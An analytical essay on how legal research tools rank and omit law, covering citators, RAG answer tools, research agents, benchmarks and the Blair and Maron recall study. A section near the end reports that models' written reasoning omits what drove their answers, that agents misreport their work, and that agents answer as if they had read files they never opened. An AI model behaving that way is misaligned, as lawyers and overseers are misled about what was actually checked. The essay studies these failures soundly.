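Mart suggests that Westlaw and Lexis Advance did better partly because they could draw on decades of legal classification. West's Key Number System dates from the 1890s. West's editors summarize each point of law in a case and file the summary under a topic and subtopic, and Westlaw uses these labels to rank cases. Lexis has its own list of topics, which it has refined with machine learning since 1999. In an earlier study, Mart found that 61.7 percent of the cases retrieved through Key Numbers were relevant, compared with 36.7 percent of those retrieved through Lexis topics, which were largely computer-generated.

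The same classification may keep lawyers from finding cases that support an argument if the argument fits no existing heading. In 1989 Richard Delgado and Jean Stefancic argued that the major systems for organizing legal information lead researchers back to familiar ideas. They meant the Library of Congress subject headings, the indexes to legal periodicals and the West digests, which use the Key Numbers. They called the problem the "triple helix dilemma" because these systems reproduce existing ways of thinking much as the double helix of DNA reproduces an organism's traits.

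Harker argues that full-text search has not solved this problem, even though users no longer have to choose a heading, because the old schemes persist inside the algorithms and are now harder to notice. Someone using a printed digest could see the heading "Parent and Child", with its subtopic on parentage and legitimacy, and ask what view of the family it reflected. A Westlaw user who types a question about an unmarried father's rights may never see the heading, even if it affects the order of her results.

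Suppose a lawyer searches for cases on a company's liability for a data breach. The editors may have filed some under negligence, others under contracts and others under consumer protection. If the ranking software favors cases that share a topic with the strongest matches, it may fill the first page with negligence decisions and push down a contract case that would have won the lawyer's motion. A search on an old subject such as the rescission of contracts would not have this problem, because editors have filed the relevant cases under the same heading for over a century.

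The mechanism is plausible, but there is little evidence for its effects. Mart thinks newer databases might do better in emerging areas of law, but she does not report her results by the age of the topic. She also notes that law schools teach contracts under much the same headings as West uses, from formation to breach. Lawyers and judges might therefore think in these categories even if no software used them. Separating the influence of the software from that of legal education would require running searches on old and new subjects with the classification features on and then off, which only the vendors can do.

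### How a citator produces its labels

A citator's warnings also depend on classification. An editor or a program must find the later cases that cite a decision, work out how each court treated it, and choose a standard description such as "overruled", "criticized" or "distinguished" (meaning that the court found the facts too different for the earlier ruling to apply). The citator then usually reduces these descriptions to one symbol next to the case name.

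Shepard's on Lexis, KeyCite on Westlaw and BCite on Bloomberg Law all use legal editors. LexisNexis' *Shepard's Outshines KeyCite as Reliable Citation Service for Legal Research* describes a 29-step editorial process carried out by lawyers. The meaning of the symbols varies between services. According to a Vanderbilt University guide, a red stop sign in Shepard's means a court may have overruled or reversed the case. An orange "Q" means the case's validity is in question, for instance because it has been superseded, and a yellow triangle covers milder treatment, including criticism.

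vLex's *Cert*, a help page for vLex's citator of that name, draws the lines elsewhere. Cert marks a superseded case red and a criticized case orange, one step more severe than Shepard's in each instance. By contrast, "distinguished" is not on its list of red or orange treatments, although it earns a yellow triangle in Shepard's. A lawyer who has learned to ignore yellow and worry about orange would therefore respond differently to the same case depending on the service she uses.

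Fully automated citators look for signs of negative treatment in the text of later opinions. Fastcase's Bad Law Bot, for example, shows a red flag if a later court cited the case negatively. Fastcase (2016) warned users that the tool did not fully replace an editorial citator. The program would miss a decision that undermined an earlier case without citing it in a recognizably negative way.

More companies entered the field once language models could read opinions. LawSites' *New Citators from vLex and Paxton* (2024) reported that vLex and the startup Paxton AI both launched citators in July 2024. The designers of such tools also choose which later cases to analyze. Midpage, another legal research company, analyzes only citations it considers authoritative, such as those by the same court. It records citations from lower courts and other jurisdictions but does not analyze how they treated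 the case. This is reasonable because those courts cannot overrule the decision, but a lawyer relying on the case would want to know if five courts in other states had rejected its reasoning.

A missing warning is the hardest signal to interpret. It may mean that someone examined every later case and found no problem, that the software misread one, or that nobody has analyzed the relevant citation yet. vLex updates most of Cert's labels weekly, so a case overruled on Monday could look sound for several days. Paxton's help page, *Citations and AI Citator*, tells users that a missing badge does not mean the case is verified good law.

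### How accurate the labels are

In 2018 the law librarian Paul Hellyer published a comparison of Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite. He collected 357 pairs of cases in which the later case cited the earlier one and at least one of the services had reported negative treatment. He then read the opinions to decide how the later court had treated the earlier case.

The three services agreed that the treatment was negative in only 53 of the 357 relationships, or 15 percent. They agreed on the type of negative treatment in about 11 percent, according to Kristina Niedringhaus, who reviewed the study for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. Some of the disagreement came from false alarms, which waste a lawyer's time but do less harm than a missing warning. After allowing for these, Hellyer found that Shepard's and KeyCite had each missed or mislabeled about one-third of the negative relationships,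 and BCite more than two-thirds.

The citators had more trouble describing what a later court had done than finding the later case. Hellyer's sample included four decisions that the US Supreme Court had overruled. Each citator mislabeled at least one of these relationships, and one mislabeled three. He also traced how an error could spread when an editor records an overruling as something milder, since the mistake can affect the labels for later cases that refer to it. The omissions were less worrying because they involved unpublished decisions.

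Most citations are neutral, and Hellyer deliberately left those out unless a service had called them negative, so these error rates do not mean that a third of all citator results are wrong. His sample also could not include negative treatment that all three services had missed, so the true share of missed warnings may be higher than he found. He showed his results to the three companies before publication and answered some of their criticisms in the article.

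*Three citators*, from the New Jersey Law Librarians Association (NJLLA), describes a smaller test that started with the judges' own words, so it could catch treatments that every service misses. A Westlaw search for "we disapprove" found 30 cases that a later New Jersey court had at least partly disapproved, and Shepard's flagged 29 of them. That is a much better result than in Hellyer's study, but disapproval is easier for an editor to spot when a court writes "we disapprove" than when it undermines a precedent without saying so.

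The choice of labels may also affect accuracy. *Yellow Flag Fever* (Kirschenfeld 2016) examined how well online citators described negative treatment and found that a service with a fixed, hierarchical vocabulary appeared only marginally more accurate. More recent comparisons of Shepard's and KeyCite come from LexisNexis, which has an interest in the result. In one comparison of 1,000 cases, the company reported that Shepard's provided three times as much analysis as KeyCite (LexisNexis 2025). More labels may make a service more informative, but the number of labels does not show how many are right.

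In *Validate Your Authority*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) used Hellyer's judgments to test four language models from 2025. They left out the relationships he considered ambiguous and obtained the full text of the later opinion for 239 of the rest. They gave each model the passage that discussed the earlier case and asked it to classify how the later opinion treated that case. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose an acceptable answer 79.1 percent of the time with five broad categories. With 16 narrower labels, the best model, GPT-5-mini, did so 67.7 percent of the time.

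Those scores look better than they are, because "distinguished" was by far the most common treatment in the sample. A program that always gave this answer would have scored about 55 percent on the narrow labels and 65 percent on the broad ones. The models also had an easier task than a real citator, since the researchers had already found the right paragraphs for them. Even so, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 9 of the 30 relationships in which the earlier case was no longer valid. Demir and Canbaz chose their models partly based on the research credits available to them, and stronger models have appeared since, so their results are a poor guide to what the best current models could do. But the results do show that a buyer judging an automated citator needs to know how often it misses an overruled case, as well as its overall accuracy.

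## How AI tools choose the sources and write the answer

With a ranked list, the lawyer has to open the cases and work out what they mean. An answer tool retrieves legal sources, selects passages from them and writes an answer with citations, so she reads a summary of the law before she reads any case. Research agents also plan the research, run several searches and decide when to stop.

### Retrieval-augmented generation

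Most answer tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The software first searches a collection, then gives a language model the user's question and some of the text it found. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, call this an "open-book" setting. A language model working alone writes from patterns it learned in training and may invent a case.

Suppose the trucking company's lawyer asks such a tool, "Does a driver have to inspect a sealed load?" In the earlier example, the state's supreme court had rejected the trial courts' view that there is no such duty. Assume here that the supreme court requires a driver to inspect the load if something suggests it is unsafe.

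The software may begin by rewriting the question as a search query, such as "truck driver duty inspect cargo", which loses the word "sealed". It can also misidentify the legal issue. Magesh and colleagues tested Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters tool that draws on practice guides, with a bar exam question about an airline's motion to dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. The answer depended on the law of negligence, but the tool retrieved material about motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. The researchers think it probably searched without first identifying the issue. A user who sees only her own question can't tell what query the software ran.

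The software then retrieves documents by the methods described earlier, including search by meaning with a top-k cut-off. It decides which collections to search and how many results to keep without showing the user these choices. Similar wording can also lead the search to the wrong sources. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, it relied on a source defining "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. Users could not prevent this with connectors because the 2024 version of Lexis+ AI did not support them.

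Next, the software chooses which of the retrieved passages to give the model. It might choose eight out of 40. If the supreme court's opinion opens by saying that drivers may usually rely on a shipper's seal, and reaches the exception ten pages later, the model may receive only the opening. The lawyer would see the opinion in the list of sources and assume that the answer took all of it into account. In 2024, Lexis+ AI, Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research all showed users the retrieved documents but not the exact passages the model received. So when Lexis+ AI answered a question about bankruptcy deadlines with a case about tax court deadlines, Magesh and colleagues could not determine whether the excerpt lacked the key information or the model failed to use it.

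Finally, the model writes the answer. It chooses which passages to use, how to reconcile them and how confident to sound. Lexis+ AI answered one question about abortion law with the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The answer cited a different case, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which described *Casey* and was still good law. The citator gave *Reynolds* a positive symbol. A lawyer who checked only that the cited case existed and was valid would have missed the error.

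### What citations leave unchecked

A careful lawyer would also read the cited cases, and citations make that easy. Suppose the tool's answer is that a driver has no duty to inspect a sealed load, and it cites five of the trial-court decisions. She opens all five and finds that each is real, still good law and supports the answer. But the answer is wrong because it omits the supreme court's decision.

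If an AI tool's answer omits a relevant court decision, the tool's rewritten version of the lawyer's query may have missed it, the cut-off for search results may have excluded it, the software may not have passed the important passage to the model, or the model may not have used it. The answer could look the same in all four cases. Citations let the lawyer check the sources the tool used, but she has to search again to find out what it left out.

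A tool can also use a source without citing it. Magesh and colleagues found many instances where Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research stated a proposition from an overruled or reversed case and gave no citation for it. They suspected that the software wrote the statement first and added citations afterward, leaving out cases with a red flag. If so, a filter meant to protect the user removed the citation that would have alerted her to the problem. The researchers inferred this design from the answers, and Thomson Reuters may have changed it since.

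Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis now offer tools that check citations automatically. Thomson Reuters (2026) says its Deep Research Verify tool checks whether the cited Westlaw or Practical Law authority supports a specific legal claim. *From Chat to Work*, by LexisNexis chief technology officer Greg Dickason (2026), describes Shepard's Verify, which checks whether each citation is real and still good law. These tools could catch an invented case or a misread holding, but as described, they start from the citations already in the document. They would probably reveal the missing supreme court decision only if a citator had linked it to one of the five cited cases.

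### How a research agent works

A basic RAG tool goes through its steps once, while a research agent repeats them, using what it has found to choose its next action. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) reduces such an agent to three actions: searching the web, opening a page and stopping. Each search returns a limited number of results, each with a title, address and short excerpt. The agent chooses which pages to open, adds their contents to a pool of evidence and writes its report from that pool. It may therefore reject a case after seeing only the title and a sentence or two.

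Some systems divide the work among several agents. *LawCompass* (2026) describes a legal research system in which a planner splits the user's question into three to five subtasks and decides whether each should use legal sources, the web or both. Other agents carry out the subtasks in parallel, and a final agent removes duplicate evidence and writes the report. The designers therefore decided in advance roughly how many parts each legal question would be split into.

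The agent that writes the report may also depend on summaries written by other agents. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examined a system in which the writing agent draws on a plan, a list of verified sources and research notes of about one page each. Evaluators checked each sentence of its reports against this material. A sentence could pass that check and still misstate the law if the note described the case incorrectly.

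The rule for when to stop searching matters as much as the searches. *L-MARS* (2025) describes a system for answering US bar exam questions in which an agent judges whether the evidence is "sufficient". Under the agent's instructions, which the paper includes, the evidence is sufficient if at least one result contains a specific rule, statute, holding or exception that directly addresses the core issue. That test is sensible for a multiple-choice question, but in the trucking example the first trial-court decision could satisfy it before the system had looked for any adverse authority. L-MARS also deletes results that contain certain error messages, such as "Request timed out", before they reach the agent, so a relevant page that failed to load would be lost at that point.

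The table follows an invented agent as it researches the trucking question. The lawyer sees only the final report.

| Step | What the agent does | Hidden decision |
|---|---|---|
| Split the question | Creates subtasks on state case law, federal safety rules and industry practice | It does not investigate whether the shipper shares the liability |
| Choose sources | Uses a case-law database for the first subtask and the web for the others | It does not consult a treatise on trucking law |
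| Search | Looks for "truck driver" near "sealed load" | It does not try "commercial motor vehicle operator", the supreme court's term |
| Open results | Reads four of the 20 cases returned | It skips an appeals court opinion because the excerpt is about damages |
| Drop a line of inquiry | Abandons the question of unsafe loads after one search finds little | It treats a failed search as a sign that there is no law on the point |
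| Stop | Ends the research after reading several trial-court decisions that agree | It treats their agreement as proof that the law is settled |
| Write | Reports that courts have "consistently" found no duty | It does not mention the abandoned line of inquiry |

None of these decisions is absurd, and a junior lawyer in a hurry might make several of them. Taking more steps can give an agent more chances to miss the controlling case, but it can also give the agent chances to recover that a single-pass tool would not have. If the appeals court opinion the agent skipped cites the supreme court's decision, opening that opinion would have led it to the right answer.

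### What the makers say about CoCounsel Legal and Protégé

Thomson Reuters released a new version of CoCounsel Legal in the United States on August 20, 2026. The company built it on the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building AI agents, and says it can plan, reason and carry out work at the level of a senior associate. The company also says the product combines "transparent reasoning" with answers backed by citations.

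The research component, Deep Research, dates from August 2025. Dahn (2025), in *Thomson Reuters Is Changing Legal Research Forever*, writes that its agents review what they find, change course and use several Westlaw tools in parallel, including KeyCite, notes on statutes and the Key Number System. The old legal categories discussed in the previous section may therefore affect where an agent looks, as well as how the software ranks what it finds. Dahn writes that experienced attorneys instructed the agents in how to approach research, but his article does not give the instructions.

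Thomson Reuters' help page *Use Deep Research* promises "step-by-step research notes" and a report with arguments on both sides of an issue, but warns users never to advise a client or write a brief based on a report without further research. The company's announcement of the British version makes a stronger claim about what users can see, saying that the tool generates research plans, explains its process and "traces its logic". Thomson Reuters' Australian page *How trustworthy content transforms legal deep research* says the tool will show its working so that the user can review and refine the result.

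LexisNexis puts more emphasis on relieving the lawyer of choices. In an August 2026 article about the company's products, including its assistant Protégé, Dickason describes a system that understands a goal, identifies which information matters, selects a model or agent and calls the right tools, so the lawyer no longer has to prompt separate tools step by step. He adds that the system has to prioritize because more information isn't automatically better. That is true of any research, but each decision to prioritize one source pushes another out of view.

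The lawyer may not know which model did the work, either. Three law librarians compared Lexis+ AI, Westlaw Precision AI and vLex's Vincent AI in February 2025 and reported that none of the vendors disclosed which models they used, according to LawNext's *In AI Smackdown, Law Librarians Compare Legal AI Research Platforms* (2025). Thomson Reuters has since named Anthropic's toolkit, and says that its own model, Thomson, powers CoCounsel's document-review tables. These disclosures do not tell a user which model handled a particular step of her research. Dickason argues in his June article that what matters is how well the platform understands legal work, not which model is running. His August article lists "auditability" among the platform's controls but does not say what record an individual lawyer would see.

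### Early tests of accuracy

Nobody appears to have published an independent test of the August 2026 version of CoCounsel Legal or the current version of Protégé. Tests of earlier products and the underlying models give some idea of what to look for.

Magesh and colleagues ran the best-known test of AI legal research tools in spring 2024. They used 202 questions. They took 40 word for word from an existing set of legal test questions and from bar exam practice materials, and wrote or adapted the other 162. They registered the questions publicly before the test so they could not later choose the ones that made a product look bad. Eighty were general research questions, 70 concerned particular jurisdictions or changes in the law, 30 asked for simple facts about cases or citations, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers graded the answers by hand. Another grader, who had not seen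 the original grades, agreed with 85.4 percent of them in a sample of 48.

Lexis+ AI answered 65 percent of the questions accurately, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42 percent accurately (41 percent in one part of the paper). Ask Practical Law AI was accurate on about 20 percent, largely because it gave incomplete answers to more than 60 percent. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on about 17 percent of the questions and Westlaw on about 33 percent. The published version, *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), gives the same accuracy figures for Lexis+ AI and Westlaw.

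The two companies' tools tended to go wrong at different steps. Poor retrieval contributed to 47 percent of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers but only 20 percent of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors contributed to 28 percent of Lexis+ AI's and 61 percent of Westlaw's. Some hallucinations had several causes, and the researchers had to infer them without seeing how the tools worked internally. The difference still matters to users because rereading the cited cases may expose faulty reasoning, while poor retrieval calls for a new search.

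These results are dated, because LexisNexis released a second-generation product soon after the test. The error rates were also never an estimate for everyday use, because the researchers deliberately chose difficult questions. The results show little about whether the tools left out relevant law, since the researchers counted an answer as correct if what it said was true and relevant, even if it did not fully address the question. An answer that left out an important exception could therefore count toward the 65 percent.

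The librarians' comparison in 2025 was much smaller, with only three questions, but it revealed omissions. All three tools gave the right standard for appealing a class certification decision in California, but Lexis+ AI did not mention the "death knell" doctrine, under which a party must appeal immediately when a court refuses to let a class action proceed. A lawyer who relied on that answer could have missed the deadline. On another question, about a new California law on leave after reproductive loss, Vincent AI found a relevant regulation that the other two missed. It also reached the opposite conclusion from them, partly because it relied on an assumption that the librarian testing it thought arguable.

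*VLAIR* (2025), by the AI-testing company Vals AI, compared four AI products with lawyers who could use any research tool except generative AI. Law firms supplied 200 questions with model answers, and Vals AI later discarded one question. Lawyers and librarians graded the responses without knowing who had written them. The legal products Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage scored between 74 and 78 percent overall, as did ChatGPT. The lawyers scored 69 percent, perhaps partly because their shorter answers left out elements that the graders expected.

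That is good evidence that AI tools can match unaided lawyers on many self-contained questions, but weaker evidence that they find the right sources by themselves, partly because Vals AI told each participant where to look. Its instructions included "Search California primary law to answer this question." Vals AI acknowledges that it may not have fully tested the products' ability to choose sources.

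The scoring also deducted little for a missing authority. An answer that cited a lower court when a higher court had decided the same matter earned two of the three points for sources. Sources counted for 40 percent of the total, so an otherwise perfect answer that missed the state supreme court's decision could still score about 87 percent.

Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* pointed out that all the market leaders were missing from the results. According to Vals AI, vendors that had agreed to a legal research test as part of an earlier study opted out when the test became a separate study. Vals AI allows participants to withdraw before publication, and it has a commercial relationship with at least one of the participants that remained.

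### Tests that count missing law

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested Westlaw and Lexis tools that survey the law of all 50 states, and measured their recall. The researchers asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about whether a given state had a particular rule on unemployment insurance. The answer key came from a survey that lawyers at the US Department of Labor compile every year. The researchers also tested STARA, a research tool that several of them had helped to develop.

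| Tool | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 91% | 50% | 58% |
| Lexis+ AI | 29% | 69% | 64% |
| STARA | 87% | 76% | 83% |

Lexis+ AI was more accurate overall than Westlaw AI even though it found less than a third of the rules in the answer key. Many states do not have the rule, so a tool that leaves most states off its list will often be right. One question was which states offer an alternative way of calculating whether a worker has earned enough to qualify for benefits. The Department of Labor listed 38. Lexis+ AI found 15 of them, while Westlaw AI found 37 but added 12 other states, only one of which belonged there. A lawyer would have discovered the false entries on the Westlaw list by reading the statutes it cited, but checking the Lexis citations would not have told her about the 23 states it missed.

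The way the lawyer entered the question also affected the answer. Lexis+ AI could survey all the states at once or up to three at a time. When the researchers asked it 24 questions both ways, 12 of the answers changed. Its accuracy was 66 percent in the full survey and 83 percent with three states at a time. A user knows she is choosing how many states to cover, but she has no reason to think the choice will change what the tool reports about any one state. Westlaw AI answered "yes" to all 24 questions both ways, and seven of those answers were wrong. It also limited queries to 300 characters, so the researchers had to shorten the background they gave it, which may account for some of its mistakes.

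The answer key was incomplete. STARA appeared to have made 181 false claims that a state had a rule, but when the researchers read the statutes, they found that 135 of the claims were right. The government's lawyers had missed those rules in a survey that takes a team more than six months. Correcting for this raised STARA's accuracy to 92 percent. The researchers did not make the same correction across the commercial tools' results, so the gap between STARA and its competitors may be somewhat overstated. But in a sample of three questions, only 5 of Westlaw AI's 47 apparent false claims were right, so a more complete key would probably not have raised its precision much.

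Even STARA missed some laws because of a hidden software decision. To save computing time, the researchers had it discard provisions that did not match certain word patterns before the language model read anything. It missed 69 rules in all, 24 of them on two questions where wording varies widely between states. The researchers could trace the problem because they had designed the filter, but users of a commercial product could not have traced it.

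*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), another Vals AI project, is the most demanding test of research agents so far. It tested 13 language models on 413 questions. Each model had web search, CourtListener's case-law search and tools for reading documents. Practicing attorneys wrote the questions and listed everything a correct answer had to contain, including the authorities it had to cite. An answer passed only if it met every requirement and all its citations were correct.

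The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed on 42.9 percent of the questions, and the average was about 27 percent. Yet Opus 4.8 earned 85.4 percent of the available partial credit. The two scores differ so much because an answer had to meet every requirement to pass, and each question had about nine. An agent that met each of nine requirements 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, would meet all nine only 39 percent of the time. But many of the omissions were serious, and about 41 percent of the failed answers missed at least one of the requirements that the attorneys had weighted most heavily, which included the central legal conclusion.

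The agents passed 20.4 percent of the time on questions that required them to reconcile several authorities, compared with 29.9 percent on the rest. The trucking question also requires this, since the supreme court and the trial courts disagree.

More searching did not help much. Opus 4.8 averaged 28.7 tool calls per question, while Kimi K2.6 averaged 112.3 and passed only 15.5 percent of the time. Agents had three hours per question, but 95 percent of the runs ended within about 50 minutes. The agents mostly stopped because they treated the work as finished, and usually it was not. A long list of completed searches is therefore weak evidence that an agent has found the controlling law.

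The results are also relevant to Dickason's view that the model matters less than the platform. With the same tools and questions, the pass rate ranged from 12.6 to 42.9 percent depending on the model. When a platform selects the model automatically, that choice could greatly affect the answer, although a company that tests models carefully may choose better than the lawyer would.

*Legal Research Bench* also has limits. A language model graded the answers, though it agreed with the majority of a panel of attorneys on 86.7 percent of a sample of responses. The agents relied on free sources, so their scores do not show how the same models would perform with Westlaw's or LexisNexis's collections and citators. Newer models have also appeared since the test. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) observes that studies of legal AI come out slowly while the products change quickly, and that each study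 covers particular tools and tasks at one point in time. A lawyer choosing a product today therefore has to extrapolate from tests of other tools or earlier versions.

### Whether the displayed reasoning matches the work

Research notes like those in Deep Research could reduce this uncertainty if they accurately described what the agent did. A lawyer who read that the agent had abandoned the question of unsafe loads after one search could pursue it herself.

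Language models often write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. To test whether this reasoning reflects what produced the answer, researchers change something in the question, such as adding a hint that the answer is B. If the model switches to B but its reasoning doesn't mention the hint, the reasoning has left out something that affected the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that models frequently did this in experiments in 2023 and 2025. *Opening the Black Box* (2026) reviews further examples. Changing the order of multiple-choice options could change a model's answer, and the model would then give a logical-sounding justification unrelated to the order. Models also corrected their own mistakes without revising the written reasoning.

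A lawyer could give such a hint without meaning to. If she writes, "I assume a driver has no duty to inspect a sealed load," an agent might favor cases that support her assumption. Its notes could still describe the search as a neutral survey of the case law, and she would not know that her wording had influenced the result.

Other findings are more encouraging. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites work from 2025 indicating that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task. Answering a difficult legal question takes many steps, so it may well be such a task. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a comparison in which three models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than models without that training, although the comparison used only one kind of hint. It also reports that a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because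 it omits key factors from its reasoning. Such omissions may be the larger problem for legal research, since an agent's notes could be entirely true and still not mention a database it decided not to search.

A model's written reasoning can also mislead readers about when it chose its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites a 2026 study which found that models often continue to produce reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. An agent's notes might therefore appear to weigh both sides of the trucking question when its answer was already fixed.

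An agent's searches are easier to verify than its reasoning, because the software can record every query it runs and every page it opens. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) used such records to check 2,356 claims from 409 reports that programming agents wrote about their own work. These included claims about what the agent had observed and how much of the task it had completed. The researchers also built an automated detector for false claims. Nobody appears to have done a comparable study of legal research agents.

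*MCAIR* (2026) addresses agents that cannot read a required file but answer as though they had, a failure that could easily occur in legal work. It classifies an agent as honest if the agent admits that it could not open the file or that it used other material instead, and as unfaithful if it gives a polished answer without disclosing the problem. Under this rule, a legal agent that failed to open the supreme court's opinion and relied on a blog post about it would have to say so. The rule would not cover an agent that never looked for the opinion, since that agent would have no failed attempt to disclose.

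Training may contribute to the problem. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) notes that developers have trained some search agents only on whether the final answer is right. Such training does not reward an agent for describing its intermediate steps accurately, and the paper warns that it may produce unfaithful reasoning.

The records in *Legal Research Bench* show that a finished answer can hide how an AI tool researched it. One question asked whether a Virginia company could stop paying for two defective refrigerated trailers it had leased. Grok 4.3 cited three authorities and earned 76 percent of the credit, but the record shows that it searched only the web and never queried the case-law database. Kimi K2.6 made 174 tool calls and met every requirement for the content of the answer, yet cited no authority. Claude Opus 4.8 made 38 calls and cited eight valid authorities, but missed one requirement.

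A reader could see that Kimi's answer had no citations, but could not tell from Grok's three citations that it had skipped the case-law database. Thomson Reuters has not published a comparison of Deep Research's notes with the full record of its searches, which would be needed to check whether the notes would show a similar gap.

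## Why lawyers do not notice what a search has missed

A lawyer can check the precision of a search by reading the results, but its recall depends on relevant cases she has not seen. Even an experienced lawyer may not sense that something is missing, including in a collection she knows well. The best evidence for this comes from an experiment in which the lawyers had chosen the documents themselves.

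### The Blair and Maron experiment

Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, tested STAIRS, an IBM program for searching the text of documents, on just under 40,000 documents (about 350,000 pages) used in the defense of a large corporate lawsuit. A confidentiality agreement prevented them from naming the case, but Bauman (1994), in *Text retrieval*, identified it as the litigation over San Francisco's BART rail system, where an automatic train had run through the last station and into the parking lot.

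The two principal defense lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. Two paralegals, who knew both the case and the software, turned each request into terms-and-connectors queries. The lawyer then rated every document retrieved as vital, satisfactory, marginally relevant or irrelevant, and could ask for more searching as often as necessary. The lawyers had said they needed at least 75 percent of the relevant documents. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that he or she was satisfied with the results.

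The researchers calculated precision and recall for 40 of the requests and used the other 11 to check their methods. Precision averaged 79 percent and recall averaged 20 percent. Only one of the 40 searches reached the 75 percent recall that the lawyers thought they were getting every time. Nine searches retrieved only relevant documents, yet their recall ranged from 2.8 to 18.9 percent.

Suppose a search with these average scores returned 100 documents, 79 of them relevant. If those 79 were 20 percent of all the relevant documents, the collection held 395 relevant documents (79/0.20), and the search missed 316. A lawyer who believed the search had found at least 75 percent would have thought the collection held at most about 105 (79/0.75) and that he was missing no more than 26.

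The searches did better on the most important documents. *Full Text Retrieval* (Blair, 1986) reports an average recall of 48.2 percent for documents rated vital, but the lawyers had wanted all of them. That average leaves out 13 requests for which nobody found a vital document anywhere. If each of those requests had at least one vital document that every search missed, the average falls to 32.6 percent.

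### How the researchers counted the missed documents

Nobody could read all 40,000 documents for every request. A random sample of the whole collection would not have worked either, because a typical request had only 100 to 200 relevant documents, at most half a percent of the total. A sample of 400 would have contained one or two relevant documents. The researchers tried random sampling as a check and found no missed documents.

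The researchers looked instead for documents that had narrowly failed to match the query (Blair, 1996, *STAIRS Redux*). Suppose the successful query required four words: "driver", "inspect", "seal" and "load". The researchers would take the documents that contained the first three words but not "load", then those that contained "driver", "inspect" and "load" but not "seal", and so on. Four words can be present or absent in 2⁴, or 16, combinations. Excluding the combination with all four words and the one with none leaves 14 sets that do not overlap. The researchers also added synonyms to the queries to widen the sets.

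They then drew random samples from these sets and sent them to the lawyer who had made the request. The lawyers did not know that they were rating samples rather than the results of their own searches. If a set held 500 documents and the lawyer rated 20 of 100 sampled documents as relevant, the estimate for the set would be 100 missed documents.

This method gives an upper limit on recall because it counts only the missed documents in the sets that the researchers sampled. A relevant letter that contained none of the search words would not have been in any of those sets. In the example with 395 relevant documents, another 100 elsewhere in the collection would lower recall from 20 percent (79/395) to 16 percent (79/495). The limit is an estimate from samples, so it could be off by several points in either direction, but not by enough to bring it near 75 percent.

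### Why the lawyers were satisfied

The searches failed mainly because people described the same thing in different words. When the lawyers wanted everything about an accident, the paralegals searched for "accident" along with the relevant names. People who criticized what had happened wrote "accident", but those who might have been to blame preferred phrases such as "unfortunate situation". The minutes of one meeting began with a remark that everyone knew why they were there. For another request, the paralegals used three key terms, and the researchers later found 26 other words and phrases that led to relevant documents.

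The missed documents were therefore not a random selection. A search for "accident" was more likely to find the accusers' letters than letters from people with something to hide, which a defense lawyer would badly want to read before the other side did.

Narrowing a search made matters worse in a way the lawyers could not see. Some single words retrieved more than 10,000 documents, so the paralegals added further required words until the list was short enough to read. Blair and Maron illustrate the cost with invented probabilities. Suppose a searcher has a 60 percent chance of thinking of one useful word, and 70 percent of the relevant documents contain it. For a second word, the figures are 50 and 60 percent. The chance that a query requiring both words will retrieve a given relevant document is:

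0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.126

With five required words and a probability of 0.7 at every step, the result is 0.7¹⁰, or less than 3 percent. This exaggerates the loss because it treats the words as independent, and words on the same subject tend to occur together. Adding words still tends to exclude relevant documents, but the searcher sees only that the list is usually shorter and cleaner.

The lawyers overestimated how much their searches had found, even though they knew the documents. They and the paralegals had spent a year selecting the collection and had seen everything in it. According to Blair, they remembered the gist of the documents but not the exact words, which a text search needs. They could still recognize a useful document, and their ratings hardly changed when the researchers sent them the same documents again months later. Sometimes they said during a search that they remembered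 more relevant documents than they had found. They kept searching, but at the end they still believed they had found at least 75 percent of the relevant documents.

Blair found little support for the idea that the lawyers mistook precision for recall, taking a list full of good documents for a complete one. Searches that the lawyers accepted without revision had an average precision of 85 percent, which was not significantly higher than the average for all searches. The lawyers also asked for more searching after some lists in which every document was relevant. They evidently understood that a good list could be incomplete, but they had no way to judge how much was missing.

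In 1960 Don Swanson, an early researcher on text searching, described a similar mistake among scientists. He called it the "fallacy of abundance" because a library search turns up so much on any subject that little seems to remain hidden. A lawyer who has found 79 useful documents has plenty to read and no particular reason to suspect that 316 more exist.

### What the experiment means for hidden decisions

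STAIRS users could see nearly all of how a search worked. The paralegals chose the words and connectors, the program applied them literally, and anyone could read the query afterwards. The lawyers knowingly left the choice of words to the paralegals, whom they could question. When a lawyer personally searched for five of the requests, recall averaged 15.2 percent, compared with 10.7 percent for the paralegals, but the difference was not statistically significant.

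Blair reports that for most documents, editors had entered only the portions they considered most significant, about 100,000 of the 350,000 pages. This restriction was harder to see from the search screen, and a search could miss a document because the crucial word was on a page nobody had typed in. But the team presumably knew about this, because one of the paralegals had supervised the selection.

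The experiment therefore shows that users can control a search and still not know what it has missed. Hidden decisions add to this problem, but it exists without them. An explicit query does help a user diagnose a failure once someone has pointed it out. If a colleague tells the lawyer in the trucking example about the supreme court's decision, she can look at dut! /s "truck driver" and see why it failed to match. With a natural-language search, she may never find out why, even after being told about the decision.

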